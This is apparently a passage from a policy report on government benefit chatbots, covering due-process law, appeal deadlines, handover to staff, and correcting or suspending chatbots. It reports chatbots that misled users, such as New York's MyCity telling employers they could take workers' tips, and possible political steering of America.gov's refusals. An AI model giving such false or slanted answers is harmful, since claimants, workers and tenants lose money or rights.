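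George Eldridge, a disabled worker in Virginia, lost on all three factors of the test. The majority thought his interest weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability insurance does not depend on financial need. It considered errors less likely because the decision relied mostly on doctors' written reports, which he could see and answer. Holding a hearing before every cut-off of benefits would also have been expensive. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after his payments stopped, which shows that the test depends heavily on how judges describe each factor.

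### Replacing a telephone line with a chatbot

Suppose an American county welfare office closes its telephone line and refers everyone to a generative chatbot. The office still decides cases and holds hearings as before, but people who get a letter stopping their benefits can no longer call to ask what it means.

Benefit recipients have as strong a private interest as they did in *Goldberg*, because they depend on the money for food and rent. The chatbot does not decide who loses benefits, so the relevant risk of error is that it will stop someone from using the hearing, for example by giving a wrong deadline. The best extra safeguard would be a small telephone team for people who have received a letter.

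To estimate the burden, suppose 2,000 people a month ask the chatbot about such letters and it misleads 2% of them, or 40 people, about how to appeal. Four staff would cost $20,000 a month. If they prevented only half of these mistakes, because staff make mistakes too, the office would spend $1,000 for each person protected. A family might lose roughly that much in one month without its benefit. Judges do not calculate this precisely, but on these figures the office would have difficulty arguing that the safeguard is too expensive.

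The county can reasonably reply that courts applying *Mathews* judge a procedure by how it works in most cases, not in rare ones, and that a clear letter already tells people their rights. If the letter is correct, a court may well hold that it satisfies due process whatever the chatbot says. No leading ruling gives people a general constitutional right to reach a benefits office by telephone.

Statutes give applicants further protection. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a federal court in Missouri held that the state had broken the food-assistance statute and disability law. The state's call centre was so overloaded that people applying for food assistance could not complete a required interview, and the state then rejected their applications. A chatbot that could not arrange the interview would create the same problem, even if it responded faster.

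| Conclusion about the county office | Support in current US law |
|---|---|
| It must offer a hearing before it stops welfare that depends on need | Settled by *Goldberg* |
| A conversation with the chatbot cannot replace that hearing | Follows closely from *Goldberg*, though no leading case concerns a chatbot |
| It must accept food-assistance applications without waiting for the chatbot's view | Settled by federal regulations |
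| It must provide another way to get help if a disability prevents someone from using the chatbot | Largely settled by disability law, but the office has some choice of method |
| It must keep staff available for people who have received a cut-off letter | Argument from the *Mathews* factors |
| A wrong "you do not qualify" deprives a new applicant of due process | Argument, and a weak one |

The last argument is weak because nobody has taken anything from the applicant, and the Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that mere carelessness by officials is not a deprivation under the due process clause. The argument would be stronger if the office knew about the wrong answer and did not correct it.

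### What to tell someone who has received a decision

A person who asks a chatbot about a refusal needs to know that she can appeal, when the appeal is due, where to send it, and whether she can keep her payments in the meantime. The decision letter normally has to contain this information. To identify the letter and avoid contradicting it, the chatbot should ask for the name of the benefit and the date on the letter before it gives a deadline.

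Keeping payments going is the easiest point to miss, because it often has a much earlier deadline. In 1983 Congress gave people in Eldridge's position the choice that the Court had refused them. If Social Security decides that a woman is no longer disabled, she has 60 days to appeal, but only 10 days to ask for her payments to continue during the appeal. Both periods run from the day she receives the letter, which the agency presumes to be five days after its date. For a letter dated 1 March 2027, a good answer would be:

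> You can keep your payments while you appeal if, by 16 March, you send your appeal and ask for the payments to continue. If you do not need them to continue, you have until 5 May to appeal. You can appeal online, by post or at a Social Security office. If you lose, you may have to repay what you received during the appeal, but you can ask Social Security not to collect it.

"You have 60 days to appeal" would be accurate, but a woman who relied on it and appealed in April could spend months without an income.

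British claimants usually have one month from the date of the letter to ask the department to reconsider, and can go to a tribunal only after that. Challenging a decision does not generally keep the old payments going. A chatbot trained on American websites about appeals could give a British claimant a deadline twice as long as the real one and wrongly tell her that her payments will continue while she challenges the decision.

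The chatbot should also recognise appeals. Under US food-assistance rules, a household can request a hearing by clearly telling the state agency, in speech or writing, that it wants to appeal. Typing "This is wrong and I want to appeal" into the agency's chatbot fits that description well. If the chatbot replies with general information and nobody at the agency reads the message, the household could argue that the agency ignored a valid request. The safe course is to forward every such message to the hearings office and give the user a receipt.

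### Late appeals after wrong information

Under the Social Security rules in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a claimant who does not take the next step in time loses further review by the agency and review by a court, unless she shows good cause for missing the deadline.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) rule on good cause for missing an appeal deadline, 20 CFR 404.911, is much more favorable to chatbot users than the law on backdated applications. Under *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review*, SSA considers "Whether our action misled you", and the rule gives incorrect or incomplete information about when and how to appeal as an example. Neither passage requires the information to come from an "officer or employee", so an answer from the agency's own chatbot should count. SSA's instructions to its judges, *Good Cause for Late Filing* (2017),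 also refer to agency actions that misled the claimant.

Several other parts of the regulation could help:

- If the chatbot gave the right deadline but told her that an appeal was hopeless, the example about "when and how" would not fit, but she could still argue that the agency misled her.
- If a government-wide chatbot sent her to the wrong agency and she filed there in time and in good faith, the regulation lists that as a possible good cause.
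- If she asked for more information about the decision before the deadline, she may have 60 days from the explanation to request reconsideration or a hearing. A question to the agency's chatbot might count as such a request, although the instant answer would start the 60 days at once.
- The agency must also consider disabilities and limited English, which may explain why she relied on the chatbot instead of the letter.

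German law treats mistakes in the decision letter differently from mistakes elsewhere. Under section 66 of the Social Courts Act, if the letter's instructions on how to appeal are missing or wrong, the claimant has a year to appeal instead of the usual month, and need not show that the error affected her. If the letter was correct but a chatbot gave her wrong information, she does not get this extension. She would have to use section 67, which excuses people who missed a deadline through no fault of their own and gives them a month to act after the obstacle ends. The authority could argue that she should have read the letter, but this is less convincing if its own chatbot offered to explain the letter to her.

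### How human handover works in practice

Few of the newer chatbots can pass a conversation to a member of staff. During GOV.UK Chat's pilots, some people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, but the Government Digital Service did not support this. It is working on a way to transfer users to departments within the same chat window, but describes this as a longer-term plan. The team that runs the chatbot has no access to benefit records, so each department would have to supply the advisers and a secure connection.

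The US Department of Veterans Affairs announced its beta chatbot in August 2026. It uses a large language model and appears on the department's "Contact Us" page, where many people go because they want to reach someone. Will reports that the chatbot tells users where to find answers but does not connect them with a person, and that the department promised on its website to add live support from staff later in the year. It would have been better to add that support before putting the chatbot on the page. The department also warns that the chatbot is not for emergencies or medical use. Dille (2026) reports in *VA plans further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration* that in November the department was planning more website releases for the new year and working with America.gov on how AI tools interact with its site.

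The most evidence comes from Social Security, because its telephone chatbot answers a national helpline. The chatbot asks callers what they need and can answer 74 common questions, so it is closer to a scripted chatbot than to GOV.UK Chat. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000 the year before. The agency served 68 million callers, an increase of 65%.

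Automation accounts for all of that growth. Staff served about 33 million callers, answering 9.3 million who stayed on the line and calling back another 23.8 million. The audit's figures imply that staff served roughly 38 million the year before, although the auditors did not check the earlier data. The agency had lost 13% of its helpline staff by June 2025, before it brought in about 1,000 people a day from local offices.

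It is much less clear whether automation helped the callers it handled. In the agency's survey, 87% of respondents said that staff had resolved their problem on first contact, but the agency does not survey callers who dealt only with automation. Those callers can leave feedback on the website, but not if they phoned because they have no internet access.

Individual accounts suggest what such a survey might find. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes how John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called to ask how his son could avoid overpayments. The chatbot kept answering other questions and ignored the keys he pressed. He reached a person only after it malfunctioned. The agency's former chief information officer said her team had worked on such a chatbot but wanted to clean up its source material first.

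*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* reports on about 25 test calls to Social Security's phone chatbot by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. In some calls the chatbot confused retirement benefits with SSI, the benefit for which a telephone enquiry can protect the filing date. Callers can try saying "agent" to reach a person, but they have to know the word. A legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that one client who asked about appealing against an overpayment was told about railway pensions, and that the chatbot disconnected other clients once it classed their questions as answered. She also said the chatbot had improved dramatically since its launch. About 25 informal calls are too few to measure its accuracy.

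Callers who get past the chatbot still have to wait in a queue. In June 2025 the Social Security Administration reported an average speed of answer of 13.3 minutes, while people who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The published figure was so much lower because it counted everyone who accepted a callback as having waited zero minutes. By September the average hold had fallen to 19 minutes, but callbacks still took about an hour.

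About 25 million calls to SSA in the 2025 fiscal year ended with no service. Some callers hung up or missed the callback. In other cases, staff had not returned the call by the end of the day, and SSA OIG found that the system then cancelled the request instead of carrying it over. Someone calling on the last day of an appeal period could therefore lose the right to appeal. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes and says that call routing and voice automation handled 40% of calls, which does not mean that those callers got what they needed.

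### Finland's missing question channel

Handing a chatbot user over to staff also requires a secure way for them to communicate. In decision 4330/2025, Finland's Deputy-Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, found that the country's tax agency gave people no secure electronic way to ask questions about their tax. The European Network of Ombudsmen's *Measures to improve digital services in the Tax Administration* (2025) explains that the agency's online service, MyTax, was in practice the only secure channel, and people could not use it to send enquiries. The agency had also not made its email secure, although an earlier decision had required it to.

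Tax matters are mostly confidential, so this limited people's ability to deal with them electronically. Sakslin held that the agency had breached the Act on the Provision of Digital Services, which also regulates chatbots, and asked it to report by 29 January 2026 on what it had done. In April 2026, the Finnish Tax Administration (2026) fully supported the bill to allow AI advice. An agency in this position could launch a chatbot that answers general questions well but have no secure online channel for someone who needs to discuss her own tax return.

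The bill would not solve this by itself. The Finnish Government considers the bill's duty to offer human help broader than the present one because it covers an authority's services as a whole. But it explains that the help need not be immediate and that chatbot users would use the same channels as everyone else. A user could therefore have to join the telephone queue and explain everything again. This is a modest safeguard, since the government accepts that people who receive automated advice lack the remedies available against a decision.

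### When the chatbot should hand over

ACUS recommends human help when a chatbot cannot answer or the user is having difficulty. Amnesty Finland (2026) asked for something more specific in its comments on the Finnish draft. A chatbot without enough information should say that it is unsure and name the authority to contact, and it should direct people to the right authority if it belongs to the wrong one. Neither proposal covers a confident wrong answer, because the chatbot does not detect a problem and the user may not either. The triggers therefore need to include the subject and the possible harm, as well as signs of failure:

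| Trigger | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a person, in any words or language or by pressing a key | Transfer her without asking her to explain the problem first |
| She says that she has no food, may lose her home or may harm herself | Give the emergency contact at once and transfer her to trained staff |
| She mentions a refusal, a cut in benefits or a demand for repayment | Ask for the date of the letter, give the deadlines and offer an adviser before the earliest one |
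| She says that she wants to apply or appeal | Record the date, forward the request and give her a receipt |
| The answer would be that she probably does not qualify, and a missing fact could change it | Offer the application form and an adviser together |
| The answer depends on her own records | Move her to a secure channel where staff can identify her |
| She repeats the question or says that the answer is wrong | Stop after the second attempt and offer an adviser |
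| A disability or language difficulty makes the chatbot hard to use | Offer telephone, in-person or interpreted help |

When a chatbot transfers a user to an adviser, it should pass on the conversation, the official pages it used and the reason for the transfer, so that the user does not have to start again. The user should be able to see what the chatbot will pass on, and to refuse. If the office is closed, the request should stay in the queue until someone deals with it, and the office should treat the date of the request as the date of any application or appeal, as far as the law allows.

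These triggers will send many people to staff, perhaps more than the office can handle. If so, the office should serve users with the nearest deadlines first instead of making the triggers harder to meet. It should also count how many people asked for an adviser, how long they waited, how many gave up, and how many later applied or appealed. A low number of transfers may mean that the chatbot answers well, or that people cannot find out how to reach an adviser. Testers can check which by posing as claimants with a cut-off letter and trying to reach a person before the deadline.

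## Correcting or withdrawing a chatbot in use

A chatbot that passed its tests before launch can still fail later if the law changes, an official page goes out of date or someone alters its instructions. Three American chatbots have failed publicly in this way, and their operators responded slowly or explained little.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City announced its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 official web pages. At a panel in March 2024, the city's commissioner for small business services mentioned Air Canada's chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information, and said, "That can't happen to government." On 29 March the news organisation The Markup published an investigation showing that MyCity was already giving wrong information about the city's rules.

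| Question | MyCity's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | New York Labor Law, section 196-d, forbids it |
| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | A 2020 city law makes most shops and restaurants accept cash, with a fine of up to $1,000 for a first violation |
| Must landlords accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | City law has banned discrimination by lawful source of income since 2008, with some exceptions, as Quartz pointed out |

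All three answers favoured the business owner who asked. They could harm waiters, customers without bank cards and tenants with housing vouchers, who had probably never used the chatbot and had no way of knowing what it had told the business owner.

Mayor Eric Adams said a few days later that the chatbot would stay online while the city fixed it. One of his advisers compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that later improved. The city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the site was clearly marked as a trial, told users to double-check its answers and had already given thousands of people accurate answers. The city also made the warnings more prominent and told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the chatbot said yes when reporters asked whether they could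 use it for professional business advice.

The city could have blocked questions about tips, cash and housing that afternoon and left the rest of the chatbot running. Closing it entirely would have denied other users some correct answers, and the mayor had a point that software improves with use.

The city later corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025 it widened the range again, adding material from 311, its general information line. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) describes the result. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, the chatbot replied that it only knew about city government topics. When they asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also change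 the response.

The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate every week, but it had divided by the number of question-and-answer pairs its system recorded. Dividing by the number of questions people asked gave an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The office reported negative feedback as about 2% of all answers, while the auditors reported it as 71% of ratings. Neither figure is an error rate, because few users rate answers.

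The auditors recommended structured testing to find the chatbot's faults. The office replied that it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The office had no plans to end the trial.

Early in 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing the city around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, so it is unclear how much of the mayor's figure was running costs. By 4 February 2026 the chatbot was offline, more than 22 months after the first investigation. A notice on its page said that the "beta test has ended" and sent visitors to the city's main website. The notice did not tell landlords who had turned away tenants because of the chatbot that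 its advice had been wrong.

### The tax collection chatbot

The Internal Revenue Service has run a scripted chatbot for people who owe tax since December 2021. In March 2025, auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration followed 206 paths through its menus and found 29 with faulty or inadequate responses. Some led to broken links, and one offered a form without instructions for completing it. The English search box failed on 44 of 53 terms, responding to some of them with programming code.

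The 29 paths are 14% of those tested, but the share of users who got bad answers may differ, because some paths are much busier than others. A program that tests every link overnight would have found the broken links, but finding a form that lacks instructions requires a person to try using it.

The agency had no performance measures for the chatbot and had never assessed its accuracy. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked two questions about whether the information had helped, then thanked the user and said the agency was collecting the replies to improve its service. Officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor read the replies. The statistics for the live chat that staff provide alongside the chatbot were also unreliable, showing one employee handling 603 conversations at once in a system that allows three. Agency officials had nevertheless credited chatbots with reducing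 telephone calls.

TIGTA reported the faults to the agency in June 2025 and published its audit a year later. By then the agency said it had fixed the links and the inadequate answers. It also agreed to set performance measures, but so far it has promised only to evaluate which ones it might use.

### America.gov's first two days

America.gov changed its answers on the day it launched, 29 September 2026. It first said that official sources did not show widespread fraud that changed the result of the 2020 election. While President Trump was still speaking at the launch event, it began to refuse "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached him (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, 2026, *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements*). *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered a question about grocery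 prices that morning and refused it in the afternoon. By evening it was answering such questions again.

The next morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won the 2020 election, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). By late afternoon it was answering Lotz again too. AFP also found that on the day the chatbot declined to discuss election fraud, it still contradicted the president's claim about record inflation.

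There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that such questions may be so close to the limit of what the model treats as political that the response is down to chance. The service uses two models, Google's Gemini and Grok, which may differ in what they treat as political. It also stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user can get an old answer while another gets a new one. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said that the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

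Chance and stored answers readily explain why two people got different responses in the same hour, but a new filter or instruction seems a likelier reason that questions about elections, impeachment and grocery prices all began to fail on the same day. Nobody outside the government can tell whether one was added, because the General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's question about the guardrails, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

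In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and CBS News's medical correspondent, put 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics to the chatbot and found both right and wrong answers. According to the site, its answers come only from official sources, which on health include agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs. One of them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, changed its website in November 2025 to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, which contradicts many large studies. A chatbot that repeated that page accurately could mislead parents.

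### Who reads the logs

Software can find some problems in live conversations, and the Government Digital Service supplements GOV.UK Chat's automatic monitoring by reading logs for patterns of failure. But monitoring does little good if nobody has to act on it. New York's weekly reports listed inaccurate and inconsistent answers among the problems to fix, but the auditors still found inconsistent answers when they tried the chatbot.

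One named official should be responsible for the answers and have the power to switch off a topic at once, without asking whoever launched the chatbot. People who know the benefit or tax concerned should read the conversations the software flagged, a random sample of the rest and a sample of refusals. In New York, the technology office reviewed 48 questions that its chatbot should have answered and found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23, five of them about childcare.

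The public body also needs reports from outside, including from call-centre staff and advice charities, who hear from people after things go wrong. The reporting form should be open to people who have never used the chatbot. If the chatbot wrongly tells an employer that it can take its staff's tips, for example, a waiter who loses tips may be the first to discover the error.

### How a change in the law reaches the chatbot

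Most changes to benefits have a known starting date, so a team can prepare for them. Suppose a savings limit rises on 1 April. In February, lawyers write the new answer key and the department drafts the new page. In March, the team loads that page into a private copy of the chatbot and runs the test questions. On 1 April, it replaces the live page, withdraws the old one and deletes any stored answers that mention the old limit. Staff then run the test questions on the live chatbot, because the update may have failed or the model may still produce last year's figure from its training. Someone who asks on 20 March about claiming in April needs both limits, with their dates, so the team has to add the new page to the index before removing the old one.

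Court rulings are harder to prepare for. A judge can strike down a condition with immediate effect, and the department may need days to work out what its page should say. Its lawyers should tell the chatbot team the same day. Until the page is ready, the chatbot can say that a court has changed the rule and that people should still apply.

### When to correct, suspend or close

The more people an error reaches, the faster a team must act. If 300 people a day ask about a benefit and the chatbot wrongly discourages one in five, it misleads 60 people a day, or 420 a week. A proper repair can easily take a week. The Government Digital Service does not patch single questions in GOV.UK Chat, so it would have to get the source page changed or improve the whole system. Such a team needs a way to suspend a topic within hours and fix the error afterwards.

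The law gives few time limits. Finland's bill requires prompt correction and ACUS recommends it, but neither defines "prompt". The rows marked "illustration" are suggested limits for a large benefits chatbot, and a team should adapt them to its own numbers.

| Trigger | Action | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer on a minor detail, such as how long a claim takes | Correct the page | 5 working days | Illustration |
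| An answer that wrongly tells people not to apply, or gives a wrong appeal deadline, and recurs when staff ask again | Suspend the topic | 2 hours | Illustration |
| Four or more serious errors in a weekly sample of 100 answers on one topic | Suspend the topic | Same day | Illustration |
| A high-risk system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator | Without undue delay | EU AI Act, Article 26(5), from December 2027 |
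| A high-risk system causes a serious incident | The provider reports it to the regulator | Usually 15 days | EU AI Act, Article 73, from December 2027 |
| The same serious error returns after two repairs | Remove the topic permanently | Same day | Illustration |
| A quarter of topics are suspended, or no expert has read a sample for two weeks | Close the chatbot until this changes | 1 week | Illustration |

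The limit of four errors in 100 is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, a weekly sample will contain four or more about 2% of the time, so each topic will have roughly one false alarm a year. If the true rate rises to 5%, the test will detect it within one week about 74% of the time and within two weeks about 93%. A limit of two would catch more problems, but it would also suspend a topic with a 1% error rate about one week in four.

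Suspending a topic should not leave people thinking they have no claim. MyCity told users who asked about rubbish collection and cash assistance that it only knew about city government, although both are city services. A more honest message would be "We have found a mistake in our answers about this benefit. You can still apply here, or call this number." The topic should stay suspended until the chatbot passes the tests for that topic again.

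Closing the whole service takes more preparation. The public body has to keep the records for as long as people can still bring claims or appeals, add telephone staff and tell regular users where to go instead. It should also compare the chatbot with what would replace it, which may be an overloaded helpline.

### Telling people who got a wrong answer

Correcting a page helps people who ask later, but those who have already asked still believe the old answer. European data protection law requires organisations to tell people about data breaches that put them at high risk, but few laws, if any, require a public body to tell people that it misinformed them. A public body should still tell them when the mistake could make them lose money or a legal right, because most remedies for a wrong answer are useless to someone who never learns that it was wrong.

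If the chatbot's records include the version of each page it used, staff can find the answers affected by a faulty page. Suppose 6,000 answers drew on that page and 900 of them repeated the mistake. Contacting those 900 people is harder, because America.gov has no user accounts. The lack of accounts also protects people who ask about sensitive matters such as their immigration status. Requiring everyone to log in would let staff reach them, but it would be a mistake, because people with the most to fear from the government would stop asking.

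A better approach is to let users choose whether to be told about errors. With any answer about eligibility or a deadline, the chatbot could offer to message the user if the answer turns out to be wrong. It would store the email address or telephone number apart from the conversation, use it for nothing else and delete it after a fixed period. If a third of the 900 accepted, the body could tell those 300 directly.

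A reference number would help some of the others. The chatbot could print one on each saved answer, and the public body could run a page where anyone can enter the number to check whether the answer still stands. Users would not have to give their names, and the public body could keep the list of withdrawn answers after the conversations are deleted, because the list contains no personal details. Everyone else would depend on a notice in the chatbot and on advice charities telling people about the mistake. People harmed by an answer given to someone else, such as New York's tenants, can only learn of the mistake this way.

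The message must explain the mistake. A general warning that "some of our answers may have been inaccurate" would worry many people whose answers were right and give those who got wrong answers nothing to act on.

### A dated log of changes

ACUS's searchable archive of changes would suit a scripted chatbot well, because each change replaces one fixed text with another. A generative chatbot needs a log of mistakes and of changes to the system. An entry for an imaginary mistake might read:

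> 12 May 2027, 14:10. From 3 to 12 May, about 900 answers said that people with more than £16,000 in savings cannot get Pension Credit. This is wrong, because Pension Credit has no upper savings limit. If this stopped you from claiming, you can claim now and ask us to backdate it. We have corrected the page that caused the mistake.

A claimant could use this entry as evidence, and an adviser could check it against the dates in a client's case. The log should also record each new model, each important change to the chatbot's instructions and each subject it starts or stops covering. If America.gov had published such a log, anyone could have checked whether its rules changed on 29 September.

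A department can reasonably withhold the exact wording of a filter, because those details would help people get around the guardrails. This risk does not justify hiding the policy, since a user who gets a refusal already knows that the subject is restricted. Claimants' lawyers will quote the log, which may tempt a department to describe every mistake as an "improvement". To prevent this, someone outside the chatbot team, such as an auditor, should compare the log with the records from time to time.

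### Political pressure and memorandum M-26-04

A government may use its website to defend its policies. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not restrict what the government itself says. America.gov can therefore probably refuse to say who won an election without violating the amendment.

An agency has much less freedom when it explains the law. If officials told a chatbot to stop mentioning an exemption the president dislikes, people would lose money Congress had granted them, without a vote or a published rule. This would be much harder to notice than a refusal to discuss the 2020 election. Reporters asked about the election within hours, but few will ask about an exemption for disabled refugees.

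The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, of 11 December 2025, sets rules on neutrality for language models that federal agencies buy. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers may not deliberately build ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must write these two principles into their contracts and give users a way to report output that breaks them.

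Read literally, the first principle supports America.gov's original answers. "Who won the 2020 election?" is a factual question, and the answer is in official records. A refusal to answer is not false, but neutrality between the parties does not require withholding a result the government has certified. Supporters of the memorandum can fairly argue that the public should not get answers slanted by a technology company's politics. Critics object that the order is itself partisan, because the only ideological dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion.

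The memorandum's more serious weakness for government chatbots is that it mainly regulates the supplier, while the pressure may come from the customer. An agency can buy a neutral model and then give it partisan instructions. The White House would have to object to those instructions, but the chatbot was contradicting the White House's own claims.

The Information Quality Act of 2000 also requires federal agencies to let people affected by inaccurate official information ask for a correction. However, agencies can take up to 120 days to reply, and courts have generally refused to enforce the Act.

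Outsiders can detect a change much faster by asking a chatbot the same questions every hour and publishing the results. If a chatbot that normally refuses a question 5% of the time refuses it 12 times in 20, the odds of that happening by chance are far less than one in a billion, provided each response is newly generated. A site that stores answers for two hours might return the same stored answer to all 20 identical requests, so testers would have to vary the wording. They should ask about benefits, voting and immigration as well as the president's favourite claims. They should also compare the answers with the statutes as well as the official pages, because officials can rewrite the pages too.
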